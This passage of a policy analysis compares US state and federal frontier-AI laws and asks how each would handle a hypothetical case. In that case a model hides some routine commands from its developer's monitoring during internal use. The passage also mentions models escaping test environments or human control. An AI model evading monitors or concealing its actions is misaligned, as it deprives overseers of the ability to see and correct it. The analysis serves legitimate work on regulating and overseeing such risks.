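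Nothing in California's law clearly requires a separate report on the event. The loss-of-control trigger does not apply because nobody was hurt. The deception trigger applies if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The model concealed what it was doing during ordinary work, so the event meets most of these conditions. But the developer can argue that hiding some routine programming commands did not materially increase the risk of a disaster with 50 victims. The developer also makes this judgment before any official knows about the event.

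New York and Illinois use the same triggers, with a shorter deadline. In Illinois, the yearly audit will also cover the developer's rules for internal use. If a developer promised in its framework to fix monitoring gaps within a week but took a month, the auditor should find out. None of the three laws lets an official order the developer to stop using the model, but a developer that promises a pause in its framework breaks the law if it ignores that promise.

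New York's first version would probably have required a report. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It also defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk would therefore have applied to internal use, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction. The current law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and no longer includes the ban.

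The June federal draft fits the example best, because its trigger, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", describes what happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of a model it could still shut down. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets loss of control broadly enough to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that hides some of its commands without breaking out, although a cautious company would report it.

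Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside assessor, whose work would also cover internal use. A new under secretary for AI security could order an extra assessment after an incident. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

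The secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The order would normally also cover any new model the developer made by modifying the original model's weights.

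The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster would have to be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A secretary who read this broadly could argue that a model with strong hacking skills is a present risk as soon as it starts avoiding its monitors. The developer would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that, and would probably win if the model had evaded only one log.

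### Why the danger is hard to put into a statute

Most laws about harm start from an injured person, such as a job applicant who complains about a biased program or a burned customer who sues the maker of a kettle. The monitoring example has no injured person, so legislators have to define the danger by what the model did or might do next. The state laws do this with casualty figures, which look precise, but applying them means guessing whether a hidden command could one day contribute to 50 deaths.

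If lawmakers removed the figures and required reports of every unexpected action, developers running thousands of AI agents could send in so many trivial reports that officials missed the serious ones. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses, but pilots and controllers largely agree on what counts as one, whereas AI developers have no such agreement about a near loss of control.

The lack of accepted tests makes this worse. The FRONTIER Act would have each assessor propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. The government would revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. The assessor would use its methods to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $2 billion in benefits a year and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of disaster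 is below 2 percent. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of losing control from a 3 percent chance, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Drafters describe what models do in terms borrowed from criminal law, which makes intent a problem. All the American definitions include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Those crimes depend on what the person meant to do, and there is no settled way to establish what a model meant. The word "deceptive" raises the same problem, because the model in the example may have hidden its switch of tools or may have left out a detail that seemed unimportant. The FRONTIER Act's bare phrase "loss of control" avoids the question of motive but leaves what must have happened largely undefined.

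Causation is also difficult to establish when several people and programs contribute to a disaster. Under New York's first version, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. The test in the current laws is only whether a model would "materially contribute". This is simpler, but courts must work out how much a model contributed when, for example, a criminal used it after an employee had switched off a safeguard.

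American drafters have dealt best with danger that arises before a model is sold. The state definitions cover a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and separate clauses deal with internal use. However, developers only have to publish a transparency report when they make a model available to others. Danger before sale is a bigger problem for the EU's Act, which is based on placing models on the market.

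### A separate statute for frontier models

The most developed of the several ways legislators and campaigners could close these gaps is a law written only for frontier models, such as SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Small amendments could also achieve a lot. For example, if California deleted "causing death or bodily injury" from its loss-of-control trigger, developers would also have to report cases in which no one was hurt. A federal bill sponsored by members of both parties already omits that condition.

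Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues, much as California's expert group does, that transparency builds the evidence for later rules. Near misses inside companies are some of the most useful evidence for a legislature, because they show which controls fail before anyone is hurt. A narrow law also draws less opposition. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin praises the FRONTIER Act for covering only a "handful of companies" and sparing start-ups.

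The main objection to these laws is that they give officials information but little power to act on it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* concludes that under the FRONTIER Act the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". Under the state laws, an agency could receive ten reports of models evading their monitors and have no authority to make the developer fix the monitoring.

Such laws also depend on the company noticing an incident and admitting it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public could submit a confidential report about a safety incident. But the June draft had a section against retaliation for whistleblowing, and the July bill's summary lists nothing similar. That omission matters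 most for internal models, because customers and outside researchers never see them and an employee may be the only possible source of a report.

The computing threshold is a further weakness, because the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

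### A duty of care or product liability

Under a general duty of care, legislators would not need to predict how a model might escape control. A list of reportable incidents can go out of date when models get around their safeguards in new ways, but the standard of reasonable care changes with what competent developers know. Suppose the developer in the example learned about the gap in its monitoring and left it open for six months. A court could find it careless even if it had kept every promise in its framework.

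Product liability is less useful against this danger because it mainly compensates people after an injury, and nobody in the example could sue. The threat of damages also deters too little when the possible loss exceeds the company's value. A developer worth $20 billion has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

A regulator could enforce a duty of care before anyone was hurt, and Senate negotiators considered something like this in September. No text was public at that point, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The reported terms referred only to products and releases. If the final wording did the same, it might not cover a model that never left the company, so the drafters would need to include development and internal use explicitly.

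Developers object that an open-ended standard is unfair when nobody has agreed on the tests. The objection is serious because a court deciding what a careful developer would have done needs some common practice for comparison. But courts have long judged new technologies by what their makers knew at the time, and the developer in the example knew about the gap. The political obstacle may be larger, since California, New York and Colorado all dropped open-ended standards to get laws their governors would sign.

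### A common platform with rights and labour groups

AI-safety groups could instead look for duties that rights groups and unions also want. The joint letter to Senate leaders in September 2026 came close but left out discrimination.

Some duties would serve all three groups. If companies had to keep activity logs that an AI system cannot alter, a rejected applicant could more easily prove how a recruitment program had treated them, and an engineer could more easily spot a model avoiding its monitors. Stronger whistleblower protection would also help. California and Illinois mainly protect safety staff, but a union would want the protection to cover any programmer or data-centre technician who notices a problem. A rule that a trained person must be able to overrule or stop an AI system could apply to both a hiring tool and a research agent.

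The political case is that each group brings allies the others lack. People who have never heard of frontier models worry about jobs and unfair decisions, and safety groups have recently had more success getting bills written.

A broad platform risks attracting the opponents of every group it tries to protect. A duty on logs that protects job applicants has to bind every employer that uses such software, and employers who would have ignored a law on frontier models would then lobby against the whole bill. One warning is the June federal draft, which would have required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Its sponsors left that requirement out of the FRONTIER Act.

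The groups might also disagree once legislators asked them to choose, as the drafters of the EU code had to. Rights groups that remember the outcome have good reason to ask from the start for the duties they want to be in the operative text. Safety groups would then have to decide whether to oppose a bill that dropped those duties but kept the ones safety groups want. If the alliance has not settled this in advance, it is unlikely to survive the final week of negotiations.

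### A ban or a licence for superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence outright. It is the only one of the four routes designed for an irreversible disaster. Fines, lawsuits and incident reports work only if people are still in charge afterwards and can learn from what went wrong. If a system could permanently escape human control, the law would have to stop the developer from finishing it.

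A ban needs a definition that a court can apply before the system exists. "Far exceeds human abilities" gives developers no clear point at which to stop, because models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. A computing threshold would be easier to check, but it would prohibit some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need less computation. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

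A ban on superintelligence would also not affect the model in the example, because noticing that a monitoring program misses one tool doesn't require superhuman ability.

A licence is more flexible. Before training or using a model, the developer would have to show that it can monitor the model and shut it down, so the government would not have to wait for an incident before acting. Part of the legal structure already exists. New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, including one used only inside the company, without a current disclosure statement. The statement now covers matters such as ownership and contact details. A legislature could turn it into a licence by also requiring evidence that the developer can control the model.

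The objection is that a licence is only as reliable as that evidence. If officials approve models on the basis of unreliable tests, developers gain a safety endorsement that they may not deserve and may use to defend themselves in court. Refusing a licence whenever tests are inconclusive would block nearly every advanced model, which would amount to a ban. Established companies could also bear the cost of licensing more easily than new ones. A legislature could limit these problems by granting short licences for specific uses and allowing developers more freedom as they show that their monitoring works. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise when that monitoring fails.
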